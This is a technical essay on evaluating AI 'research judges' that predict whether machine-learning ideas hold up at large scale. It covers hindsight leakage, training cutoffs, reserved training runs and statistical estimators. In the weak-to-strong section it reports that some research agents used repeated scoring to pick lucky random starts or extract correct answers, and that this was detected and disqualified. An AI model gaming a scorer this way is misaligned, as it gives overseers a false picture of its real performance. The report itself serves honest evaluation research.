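The judge doesn't need to have read the result itself. Lightning attention shows how many other clues there can be.

| Channel | What could give the outcome away |
|---|---|
| The result itself | Sun's post, if it is in the training data |
| A familiar name | The judge links "lightning attention" with a design that MiniMax gave up, without recalling why |
| Later papers | Descriptions of M2 that list softmax attention in every layer and never mention the hybrid |
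| Wording | A description written after the failure that dwells on multi-hop reasoning |
| Choice of ideas | The idea is in the test set because it disappointed unexpectedly |

Later papers are hard to screen out, because searching the training data for the test question won't find them. Zhang and Stadie call text written between the forecast date and the end of training "bridge" data. The events that settled the outcome also shaped this text, so a model can learn about the outcome from it without seeing the question.

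The choice of questions can give away answers even to a model with no later knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is answering in 2025, and that the answer is already settled, can deduce "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers this way. The problem is even worse in an audit set made up only of discordant pairs, because a judge that noticed the pattern could score 100% by reversing every small-scale ranking. The auditor should therefore mix in pairs that keep their order at large scale.

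An auditor could check the wording by training a very simple classifier on the descriptions alone. If it predicts the outcomes well from word counts, the descriptions probably contain hindsight. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions that another team had generated from news articles.

### A test set from after the cutoff

The usual defence is to test a judge only on results published after its training cutoff, the date when its training data are supposed to end. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* did this with ideas from papers at ten AI conferences. The team paired ideas only if the same paper compared them, since results from different papers may depend on different settings. Each of the 1,585 test pairs contains at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, which the team gives as the cutoff of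 its base model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Students checked the pairs against the original papers, and the rate of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of cross-checking.

The judge was GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and helped by an agent that searched for papers from before June 2024 and summarised them in full. It picked the better idea in 77% of test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with the search agent. The team asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A judge that guessed afresh each time would therefore have scored 25%, although the team describes the 52% result as no better than random guessing.

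Twenty-five researchers in natural-language processing also judged 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each topic. The expert majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the judge on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best expert for each topic after seeing the results raises the experts' score to 27 pairs (60%). The judge probably does better than a typical panel, but 45 pairs are too few to show that it beats the best researchers.

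The cleanest part of the study used 35 unpublished ideas. Language models had proposed about half of them and human experts the rest, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours testing each one. Removing ties left 33 pairs of an idea and its baseline, and the judge was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. These ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models and may have been harder to judge, so the drop from 77% does not show that the main test was contaminated. The judge did about as badly on the published pairs that the experts saw.

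The team also tested whether the judge relied on superficial features. Its accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea was the better one. It slightly favoured longer descriptions, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it. A language model then suggested hundreds of other features the judge might favour, such as more complex mathematics, and the team used the 289 that split the test set evenly enough. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the winning idea had the feature and 68.5% where it did not. For 34 features, accuracy on the second group fell below 62%, the team's threshold for concern. These biases included a preference for complex or specialised ideas.

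None of these tests examined scale. Their labels come from published results, whatever size of model the researchers used, so a judge could get every pair right and still be strongly biased toward ideas that only work at small scale.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* also tested its judges on pairs of ideas from outside language processing, reported in 2024 or later. The best judge on this newer set was right on 49% of pairs, compared with 77.1% for the best judge on the main test. The main test had no date cutoff, because the team wanted the training and test sets to cover a similar spread of years. The newer set also differed in field, in the model that wrote the descriptions and in how the pairs were chosen, so it is unclear how much contamination contributed to the drop.

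### How clean is the date?

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and the study of conference papers appeared that June. Most of the study's test papers probably existed before the model's release, so the test depends on the stated cutoff being accurate. Paleka and colleagues warn that it may not be. Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and the date may cover only the first stage of training. GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, at first answered that it had no information about any meeting that year between Presidents Biden and Xi. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because the press had discussed a visit in October.

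Paleka and colleagues recommend a buffer of a few months after the cutoff. Only the release date is a strict limit, and even then the developer may add later facts to the system prompt. GPT-4.1's poor score before fine-tuning is some evidence that it had not simply memorized the test results, but fine-tuning may have brought out knowledge that ordinary prompts did not.

A search tool can give a model later information even if the model has none of its own. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split models' written reasons into claims, dated each claim and weighted it by how much it moved the forecast. On 827 questions whose answers no model could have known, later information made up under 1% of the weight without search, but 16.7% to 18.5% with search restricted to earlier dates. Web pages can carry wrong dates, and their owners can edit them later. The ranking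 of search results can also reflect hindsight. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and found the city's virology institute prominent in the results. A judge's search agent should therefore use a fixed archive of dated versions and a search method that hasn't learned which papers later became important.

Auditors often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have remembered the answers. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff, so their forecasts tend to get worse as questions resolve further from it. Zhang and Stadie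 prove that scores alone cannot separate this effect from leakage, however many questions the auditor uses.

A second model with an earlier cutoff can help to estimate how much of a judge's accuracy comes from already knowing the outcome. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on questions about the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's average squared error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have known, the errors were about 0.23 and 0.21. DeepSeek's error therefore rose by about 0.09 more than GPT-5.1's. This is a rough estimate of the leakage, and it assumes that both models' forecasts would otherwise have worsened equally. To make the same comparison, an auditor of research judges would need enough large-scale outcomes on both sides of the judge's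 cutoff.

### Telling the judge to forget

Telling the judge to ignore everything it learned after the decision date would be much easier, but it may only partly work. Li and colleagues told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023, then compared their forecasts of events before and after their cutoffs. Human forecasters had found the two sets of questions about equally hard. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in the models' accuracy. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for geopolitical ones, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars so heavily. If the same holds for research, the instruction will work least well for the most famous ideas.

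Reading a judge's reasoning won't reliably reveal that it already knows the outcome. When Li and colleagues had the models explain their forecasts, over 98% of the explanations contained no reference to later events, but the forecasts were still more accurate than they should have been without knowledge of the outcome. Models trained specifically to reason wrote slightly cleaner explanations, but their excess accuracy was larger.

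An earlier test, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), found that such instructions work better on facts than on their consequences. A model told to ignore everything after 2018, for example, should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came later. Three models changed their answers as instructed for 82.5% of direct facts but only 19.2% of consequences. Reasoning models did much better on consequences, at about 48% to 72%. A research judge might likewise ignore the fact that MiniMax gave up lightning attention but still predict that hybrids will be bad at multi-hop reasoning. The result is compatible with Li and colleagues' findings, because a model can change its answer to a direct question and still forecast better than it should.

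Better prompts and extra training reduce the leakage further. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts based on recall help most with consequences. *TEMPO* (2026) used reinforcement learning to cut leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% on three prediction tasks. But *TEMPO* holds that any leakage invalidates an evaluation, and by that standard none of these methods is good enough.

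### Models trained only on old text

A more thorough remedy is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) built a series of these models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and up to 4 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. An auditor could train the 2020 version on small experiments from before that year and ask it about ideas that laboratories later tested in large models.

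Kelly and colleagues say that avoiding later knowledge reduces performance very little, but their largest 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 of the same size. A Gemma 3 with only 1 billion parameters averaged 58.5%. A judge this weak might fail on discordant pairs because it doesn't understand the ideas. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound.

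Old text can also contain newer material. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the model could still identify the US president in 1936. The tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens a model reads, can also reveal later developments. *SciTBERT* (2026) points out that a tokenizer built from recent text may use fewer tokens for terms that became common only later. If "SwiGLU" were a single token, for instance, a model could learn that the term would matter.

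Even a model trained on nothing written after the cutoff date would be a different judge from the one the laboratory wants to use. Testing it could show whether training on small experiments tends to produce scale bias, but a current model trained on the same experiments might be more or less biased. Using the date-limited model also wouldn't remove any hindsight from the descriptions or the choice of ideas.

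### Disguises, probes and invented variants

Removing names and rewriting descriptions makes ideas harder to recognise, but a judge may still recognise an idea from how it works. Muon, for example, is recognisable under any name from what it does to the gradient, and if the auditor removes that detail, the judge can no longer assess the idea properly. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, the judges' accuracy hardly changed when another model reworded the winning ideas. This shows that they did not depend on exact phrases, but they could still have recognised the ideas themselves. One version of the judge sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

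Zhang and Stadie prove that comparing forecasts across rewordings can detect partial memory but not complete memory. A judge that fully remembers the outcome gives the right answer to every version, just as a very good judge would.

The auditor can also ask the judge directly what happened. *IdeaScientist* (2026) asked five models about ten papers published after its cutoff for literature searches and found no reliable recall, but did not treat this as proof that the models were unaware of the papers. A model that remembered a fifth of all papers would still have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of recalling none of the ten. A model may also fail to recall a paper only because of how the auditor asked, as GPT-4o's two answers about the Biden–Xi meeting suggest. Apparent recall can be misleading too, since a model can guess plausible details from a title. To get a baseline for such guesses, the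 auditor can ask the same questions of a model released before the paper.

An auditor can test whether a judge is relying on memory by inventing a variant of a known method, changing a detail that should affect the outcome. For example, the standard version of SOAP diverged at 8 billion parameters, but a version with more up-to-date gradient information trained well. A judge that remembers only that SOAP diverged will reject both. Researchers had run both versions of SOAP, but nobody knows the outcome of a variant the auditor has invented. The auditor can then show that the judge ignored the change, but usually can't show which answer was right.

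The variants also have to look like real proposals. Paleka and colleagues examined a set of news questions to which another team had added slightly altered versions with the opposite answer. They estimate that over 90% of the questions were still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit. A judge could likewise recognize an altered research idea if it combined settings that no researcher would choose.

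### A clean date or a mature outcome

Testing a judge on past ideas is still most convincing when the results appeared after its training cutoff, but large-scale outcomes take time to become clear. Suppose researchers publish 50 ideas a year that someone will eventually test in a large model. Half of them get a firm result within 18 months of publication, and the chance of getting one stays the same from month to month. Six months after the judge's cutoff, 25 new ideas have appeared but fewer than 3 have results. After three years, about 69 of 150 have results. By then the laboratory has probably replaced the judge with a newer model, which may have been trained on all 69.

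The auditor can get more cases by also including older ideas whose results came out after the judge's cutoff. If ideas have appeared at the same rate for many years, about 25 results arrive in the first six months after the cutoff, nearly all for older ideas. The judge's training data can't include those results, but it may include years of discussion of the ideas, or signs of which ones other laboratories adopted or dropped. For example, a judge with a cutoff in mid-2025 could not have been trained on Sun's post, but might have been trained on other researchers' reports of similar trouble with linear attention.

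Early results are also less reliable. Results published in 2025 and 2026 still conflict on whether Muon's advantage shrinks in larger models, so an auditor who used the first result after a cutoff as the label might have to change the label a few months later.

The conflict is worst for the newest judges. Li and colleagues note that the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs and therefore the fewest clean questions. They also note that comparing several models requires outcomes newer than all their cutoffs. A laboratory could audit an older judge with an earlier cutoff, but the result might not apply to its successor. To test the current judge on firm outcomes it doesn't already know, the laboratory would have to do new large runs itself after the judge has given its scores.

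## Large training runs held back to check the judge

A reserved run is a large training run whose result the laboratory uses only to check the judge. The judge gives its scores before the run takes place, when nobody knows the outcome. The laboratory can train two models that differ only in whether they use the idea, and it can include ideas that the judge would have turned down.

Past records lack the last two advantages. Models that used an idea often differed from the rest in other ways, and most ideas that laboratories dropped after a small experiment went poorly have no large-scale results. König and colleagues add that publication distorts the records further, because some developers test several variants in private and publish only the best score.

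Small controlled experiments avoid these problems, but only larger runs can confirm that their results carry over. König and colleagues note that calling a trend a "scaling law" usually amounts to claiming that it will continue at larger scale. That claim is sometimes correct, as when the Chinese developer DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Predictions fail more often when the training recipe changes as well as the size. Several groups have found, for example, that a scaling law holds only while the mix of training data stays the same.

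A research judge has to make this harder kind of prediction, since every idea is a change to the recipe. It also has to be more precise than a developer planning one run, who may accept a 1% error in predicting a large model's loss. The dispute over whether Muon's advantage shrinks involves roughly 1.2% of the loss, so two forecasts with errors of 1% each could easily rank the wrong optimiser first.

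### What the runs cost

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, or 6rN² if tokens per parameter stay fixed at r. A model with ten times the parameters then also needs ten times the tokens, so it takes a hundred times the compute. The table assumes 20 tokens per parameter, 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each H100, and a price of about $3 an hour, which is implied by the costs Wang and colleagues reported.

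| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | H100-hours | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 3 billion | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 | $7.50 |
| 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 250 | $750 |
| 15 billion | 300 billion | 2.7 × 10²² | 25,000 | $75,000 |
| 150 billion | 3 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 million | $7.5 million |

A frontier run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $280 million on the same assumptions, so no laboratory will train two such models to check a judge's opinion of one idea. Reserved runs at 15 billion parameters are more realistic. One run for each of twenty ideas, plus four baseline runs, would cost about $1.8 million in total, less than 1% of the cost of the frontier run. These runs would test the judge on models a hundred times larger than the small models in the table. The frontier run would still use nearly 4,000 times as much compute as each of them, so applying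 the results at that scale would be an extrapolation.

All the ideas can share the same baseline runs. If the results of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between one run with the idea and one without has a standard deviation of 1.41σ. Averaging four baseline runs reduces this to 1.12σ. The extra runs are most useful for the baseline because if it had only one run, and that run happened to do badly, every idea would look better than it is. A standard rule for comparing k treatments with one control is to give the control about √k times as many runs as each treatment, which means four or five baseline runs for twenty ideas tested once each.

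Testing several ideas in the same run saves much more. In a suitably balanced set of 16 runs, each of 15 ideas can be present in eight runs and absent from the other eight. Each idea's estimated gain is the difference between two averages of eight runs, and its variance is an eighth of what it would be if the laboratory spent the same 16 runs on one baseline and 15 single ideas. But this design assumes that gains add up on the chosen scale of measurement, and in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues the gains overlapped heavily. Some ideas, such as two rival optimisers, also can't be used in the same model.

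### Setting up the test

The laboratory first records the judge's scores, the exact version of the judge, its prompt, the small-scale results it saw, and what will count as success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a similar safeguard for AI agents that invent training methods. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training began, and the system later posted that paper unchanged with the result, so the agent could not adjust its explanation to fit. For a judge, the record should also say what happens if a run diverges, because quietly dropping such runs would remove some of the clearest failures. The engineers who do the runs should not see the scores, since they might try harder to rescue an idea that the judge liked.

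Next the laboratory draws the ideas to test, giving every idea some chance of selection. Testing only the ideas the judge ranked highest would show how often they fall short, but would miss good ideas that it ranked low. The chances can differ, but the laboratory has to know them to weight the results later. An idea that the laboratory would test at large scale anyway can have a probability of 1, as long as the laboratory made that decision before the draw.

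Suppose the laboratory also has a scale-aware reference, a simple forecaster that measures each idea's gain at three small sizes and extends the trend. If the judge and the reference both predict that an idea will help, a large run can't show which is the better forecaster. If only the judge predicts this, the run will show which of them is wrong, so the laboratory should give such ideas a higher chance of selection. It still needs some runs where the two agree, because they may share a mistake.

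The baseline should get as much tuning as the idea, or the large runs may repeat the faulty comparisons that mislead small experiments. A full search for the best settings takes too much compute at 15 billion parameters, so the laboratory has to tune both at smaller sizes and use a rule to carry the settings over. A rule that suits the baseline may not suit the idea, as happened with Muon's weight decay, so the laboratory should fix a separate rule for each before the large runs start.

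Repeating each comparison at two intermediate sizes, with a tenth and a hundredth of the compute, adds only 11% to the compute required. If an idea fails at 15 billion parameters, these runs can show whether its gain shrank steadily, as expected if the benefit fades with scale, or disappeared suddenly, as expected if part of the implementation broke. The auditor can also ask the judge about each size separately. Once all the results are in, the laboratory may want to train the judge on them, but they would then no longer be a fresh test for the next version.

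### Weighting the results

Suppose the judge and the reference each predict whether each of 500 ideas will help a model with 15 billion parameters. They agree on 400 ideas and disagree on 100. The laboratory randomly picks 5 of the 400 and 15 of the 100. The judge is wrong about 1 of the 5 and 9 of the 15.

| Group | Ideas | Reserved runs | Judge wrong | Error rate | Ideas each run represents | Estimated errors |
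|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and reference agree | 400 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 80 | 80 |
| Judge and reference disagree | 100 | 15 | 9 | 60% | 6.67 | 60 |
| Total | 500 | 20 | 10 | | | 140 |

The judge was wrong in half of the runs, but the laboratory deliberately picked hard cases. Counting each run as the number of ideas it represents gives 140 errors among 500 ideas, or 28%. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, gives an idea with a 1-in-80 chance of selection a weight of 80. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces it to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

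The estimate of 28% is very uncertain. If the judge had been wrong about two of the five agreed ideas instead of one, the estimate would have been 44%. The standard error is about 15 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the runs for those five ideas.

Disagreements are much better for comparing the judge with the reference. The two are right or wrong together on the 400 ideas they agree on, so those ideas cannot affect the difference between their error rates. On each of the other 100, exactly one of them is right. The judge was wrong in 9 of the 15 runs, so the reference was wrong in 6, which puts the reference's estimated error rate over all 500 ideas at 24%, 4 points below the judge's. Even this comparison is weak, because if the two were equally likely to be wrong when they disagree, the judge would still be wrong in 9 or more of 15 runs about 30% of the time.

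The best allocation therefore depends on the question. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, propose collecting expensive results mainly where a model is uncertain and relying on its predictions where it is confident. For estimating an average, each item's chance of selection should be proportional to the typical size of its prediction error. Suppose the laboratory had correctly guessed in advance that the judge's error rate was 20% on agreed ideas and 60% on disputed ones. A single idea's outcome (1 if the judge is wrong, 0 if not) would typically differ from its group's rate by 0.40 for agreed ideas and 0.49 for disputed ones. By this rule, a disputed idea should be only about 1.2 times as likely to get a run as an agreed one, whereas in the example it was 12 times as likely. The laboratory would have done about 15 runs on agreed ideas and 5 on disputed ones, the reverse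 of what it did, and the standard error of the overall rate would have fallen to about 9 points.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) shows a danger in following such estimates too closely. When its predictor was trained on a small dataset, it estimated its own uncertainty poorly. Some cases got extreme chances of selection, which made the final estimate highly variable. A laboratory with few large-scale results is in the same position, so it would be wise to give every idea a minimum chance of selection.

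### Combining a few runs with many predictions

After twenty reserved runs, the other 480 ideas have only predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use those predictions without assuming they are accurate. The method averages the predictions for the ideas without results, then subtracts the average error (prediction minus result) for the ideas with results.

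Suppose a laboratory has 500 ideas and picks twenty at random, with equal chances, for large training runs. The predicted gains average 3.0% for the 480 untested ideas and 3.4% for the twenty tested ones, but the tested ideas' actual gains average only 2.4%. The predictions for the tested ideas were 1.0 point too high on average, and subtracting that from 3.0% gives a corrected estimate of 2.0% for the average gain. The runs alone would have given 2.4%, because the draw happened to include more than its share of promising ideas.

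The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96·√(s²ₑ/n + s²ₚ/N), where n is the number of runs, N is the number of untested ideas, sₑ is the standard deviation of the prediction errors and sₚ is that of the predictions. With 20 runs, if the standard deviation is 2 points for measured gains, 1 point for prediction errors and 1.7 points for predictions, the interval is about ±0.46 points. Without the predictions, it would be ±0.88 points, and the laboratory would need about 71 runs to narrow it to ±0.46.

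The method works even if the predictor is badly biased, but it makes other assumptions. The tested and untested ideas must come from the same distribution, which random selection ensures. If the laboratory ran only the top twenty, the predictor's error on those could be quite different from its error on the rest. When ideas have unequal chances of being selected, each error must be weighted as in the example of the 500 ideas. The predictor must also not have learned from the reserved runs. The simple interval assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful for twenty runs if a few ideas fail very badly. Angelopoulos and colleagues give other versions that don't need this approximation, and trace the basic estimator to survey sampling, where statisticians have long used it.

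Poor predictions can widen the interval instead of narrowing it. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ, that sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the measured results, and at λ = 1 it is the same as in the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ. In the example, predictions and outcomes have a correlation of 0.87. If the correlation were 0.5, even unlimited predictions and the best possible λ would make twenty runs only as informative as about 27 runs without predictions. At 0.3, the equivalent would be about 22 runs.

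In practice the laboratory has to choose λ from the same few runs. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses this for normally distributed data and finds that predictions help only above a minimum number of measured results, which depends on the correlation between predictions and results. With no correlation, the method always does worse than ignoring the predictions. A research judge may predict small-scale results well but large-scale results badly, and the laboratory can learn the large-scale correlation only from the runs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning how many expensive results a study needs. It warns that counting predictions as measured results makes the required number look too small.

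If the predictions in the example come from the judge being checked, the correction of 1.0 point is the judge's average error, which is what the auditor wants to know. But that number comes from the twenty runs alone, so the 480 other forecasts don't make it more precise. A second forecaster, used as a reference, can help. The auditor can calculate how far the judge's forecasts exceed the reference's on average across the untested ideas, then add how far the reference's forecasts exceeded the measured gains on average in the twenty runs. If the reference predicts large-scale gains well, this gives a more precise estimate of the judge's average error.

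### Choosing settings for more expensive runs

*AutoLLMResearch*, by Guo and colleagues, is the closest published work to training a judge on runs that use little compute and checking it on runs that use much more. In the main experiment, the team trained small Qwen3 models, the larger with 4 billion parameters, to pick settings for four kinds of task, and held back the most compute-intensive experiments for testing.

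| Task | Cheaper experiments for training | More expensive experiments for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Medium GPT-2-style models | Large GPT-2-style models, up to about 1.55 billion parameters |
| Pretraining settings | 60 to 537 million parameters, 2 to 8 billion tokens | 215 to 537 million parameters, 20 to 100 billion tokens |
| Reinforcement-learning settings | 3 billion parameters, 256 training examples | 3 billion parameters, 768 or 1,536 training examples |
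| Data mixture | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |

For each training problem, the model proposed a setting and received the result. Guo and colleagues first trained it to imitate successful attempts, including some they made by steering failed attempts towards the right answer. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for good choices across all its tries. In the test, it had one to five tries at each expensive experiment.

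The untrained 4-billion-parameter model had an average regret of 0.247 (0 is best and 1 is worst). Imitation alone reduced this to 0.144 and reinforcement learning alone to 0.190, while the two together reduced it to 0.035. The trained models also beat prompted versions of much larger models, including GPT-5. A judge with strong scale bias would reuse the best settings from the small-scale experiments, and that strategy did worse than the trained model on the pretraining and reinforcement-learning tasks.

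However, the pretraining tests used only 3 to 12 times the compute of the largest training experiment, and in the reinforcement-learning task the model being tuned stayed the same size. When the agent had more than one try, it also saw results from the compute-heavy experiment before choosing again, whereas a research judge has to commit to a judgment before any run.

The agent chose from fixed lists of settings and never had to judge a new research idea. The test looked up each result in a table of existing experiments, though for architectures some of the entries came from a statistical model fitted to such experiments. The trained agent had learned to avoid extremes. After learning from problems where the middle width was 512, it picked the middle of three widths, 640, in one architecture problem. Avoiding extremes may be a real design principle, but people who set up a grid of options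 often put their best guess in the middle, so a model could learn to pick the middle option without understanding anything about scale.

### An idea that brought no clear gain on Sonnet 4

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a new idea on a small model and then on a production one. Their agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model with answers from a weaker one. Researchers study this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

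The team measured the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct answers, a method that brings the student to 70% recovers 0.5 of the gap. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

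The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to pick lucky random starts or extract the correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries, but repeated scoring can still favour methods that suit one test. On new tasks, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while another leading method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

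The team then tried one method, EM Posterior, on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat preferences. EM Posterior had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's answers is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences, then corrects the answers and retrains the student. On Sonnet 4, the best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls EM Posterior the agents' "most effective method", but the technical account shows that a different method had reached 0.97.

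This is some of the only public evidence on whether an AI-generated idea still works on a production model, and it is consistent with the concern that small experiments favor ideas that only work at small scale. But it is a poor test of scale, because the team tried only one method and changed the data, the training system and the measure of success along with the model. The team also suspects that it failed to elicit Sonnet 4's knowledge. The method needs clear preferences from the strong model, and Sonnet 4's were too weak to correct many answers. The team had only asked it to choose A or B in a single token, without letting it reason first.

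| | Public chat data | Production chat data |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 0.78 of the gap | Not reported |
| Sonnet 4 | Not reported | +0.5 points, within noise |

The follow-up test that would take the least compute is to run the method on the small models with the production data. If it failed there too, model size could not be the whole explanation. If it worked, the larger model or its training system would become a more likely cause, though the scoring problem would remain.

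The trial also provides no evidence about ideas that had failed on the small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models, which lacked the necessary abilities, and might work on more capable ones. A laboratory that tests only the agents' winning ideas on large models would not learn whether these approaches work there.

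A follow-up by Chen and colleagues had better results with a smaller increase in model size. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and made-up claims. For each fault, the team applied a leading method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. All ten methods still helped on a test that the agents had never seen. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and raised its score in an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This shows that a weaker model can help train a stronger one, but it doesn't show whether ideas carry over from small experiments, because the agent tested its ideas on the stronger model itself.

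Chen and colleagues propose training forecasters to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it, so that long, expensive experiments go to the most promising ideas. Their logs hold 1,601 methods, most of which trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A judge could learn from the many small-scale results in such logs. But the direct test of transfer to larger models covered only ten methods, one for each fault, and all ten had already done well on small models.

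## Testing whether scores follow benefits that vanish at scale

Suppose a laboratory has a judge's scores for a set of ideas and has measured each idea's gain in a small model, S, and in a large one, L. An obvious test for scale bias, checking whether the judge gave higher scores to ideas that lost more benefit (S − L), can make a perfect judge look biased.

Suppose every idea loses exactly half its gain in the large model, so that S = 2L. The lost benefit, S − L, then equals L. A judge that predicts every large-scale gain correctly gives scores equal to L, so its scores have a correlation of 1 with the lost benefit. This happens without any bias toward ideas that fade, because ideas with larger gains lose more. If gains tend to grow with scale instead, the same effect lowers the correlation and can hide a real bias.

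The auditor should therefore remove the part of S that L predicts, by fitting a straight line, S = a + bL, across all the ideas and keeping each idea's residual, R = S − a − bL. If every gain halves at scale, the line has a slope of 2 and R is zero for every idea, so the judge's scores have nothing to correlate with. Suppose instead that the small-scale gain is the sum of a part c that carries over and an independent part u that vanishes. The slope is then 1, and R equals u apart from a constant. The scores of a judge that predicts L perfectly are uncorrelated with R. If c and u also have equal variances, the scores of a judge that predicts S perfectly have a correlation of 0.71 with R.

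R also reflects benefits that appear only in large models. Suppose L = c + v, where v is such a benefit, and c, u and v are independent with equal variances. A judge that predicts c exactly ignores u, but its scores still correlate with R at about 0.41 because it also ignores v. A positive correlation can therefore mean either that the judge overrates ideas whose benefits fade at scale or that it underrates ideas that need a large model.

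### Noise in the measured gains

Noise in L makes the residual unreliable. Suppose the laboratory tests the perfect judge again, with S = 2L, but measures L in a single run of each idea, whose noise has as much variance as the true gains. The noise lowers the slope of the fitted line from 2 to 1. R then equals the true gain minus the noise, and its correlation with the perfect judge's scores is 0.71. Averaging four large runs of each idea only reduces the correlation to 0.45. In this example the correlation is √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variance in measured L that comes from real differences between ideas, so getting the correlation below 0.1 requires a λ above 0.99.

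Repeated runs help more if the laboratory keeps their results separate. Suppose it trains each idea twice at large scale, from different random starts, and measures gains L₁ and L₂. These share the true gain but not the noise, so dividing the covariance of S with L₂ by the covariance of L₁ with L₂ estimates the correct slope of 2. The residual S − 2L₁ then contains noise from L₁ but none of the true gain, so the perfect judge's scores no longer follow the residual.

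If the judge saw the measured small-scale gains, its scores will follow the noise in S as well as u. To keep that noise out of R, the laboratory can show the judge results from one set of small runs and calculate R from another.

Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, used a similar precaution with 262 past experiments at the online retailer Zalando. To find quick measures that could stand in for a slow business measure, Provenzano split each experiment's customers into two random halves, based a decision on one half and measured its payoff on the other. Using the same customers for both made the standard method's payoff look more than twice as large (0.562 instead of 0.249). Scores for small and large models can similarly share errors if the laboratory uses the same benchmark questions for both, so it should split the questions too.

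The noise can easily be as large as the effect. Wang and colleagues measured how much results vary between random starts for OLMo3-100M and OLMo3-190M. With that much variation, if each idea were tested once at each size, the difference between its two gains would have a standard deviation of at least 0.0075 bits per byte from chance alone. Four runs at each size would halve that standard deviation.

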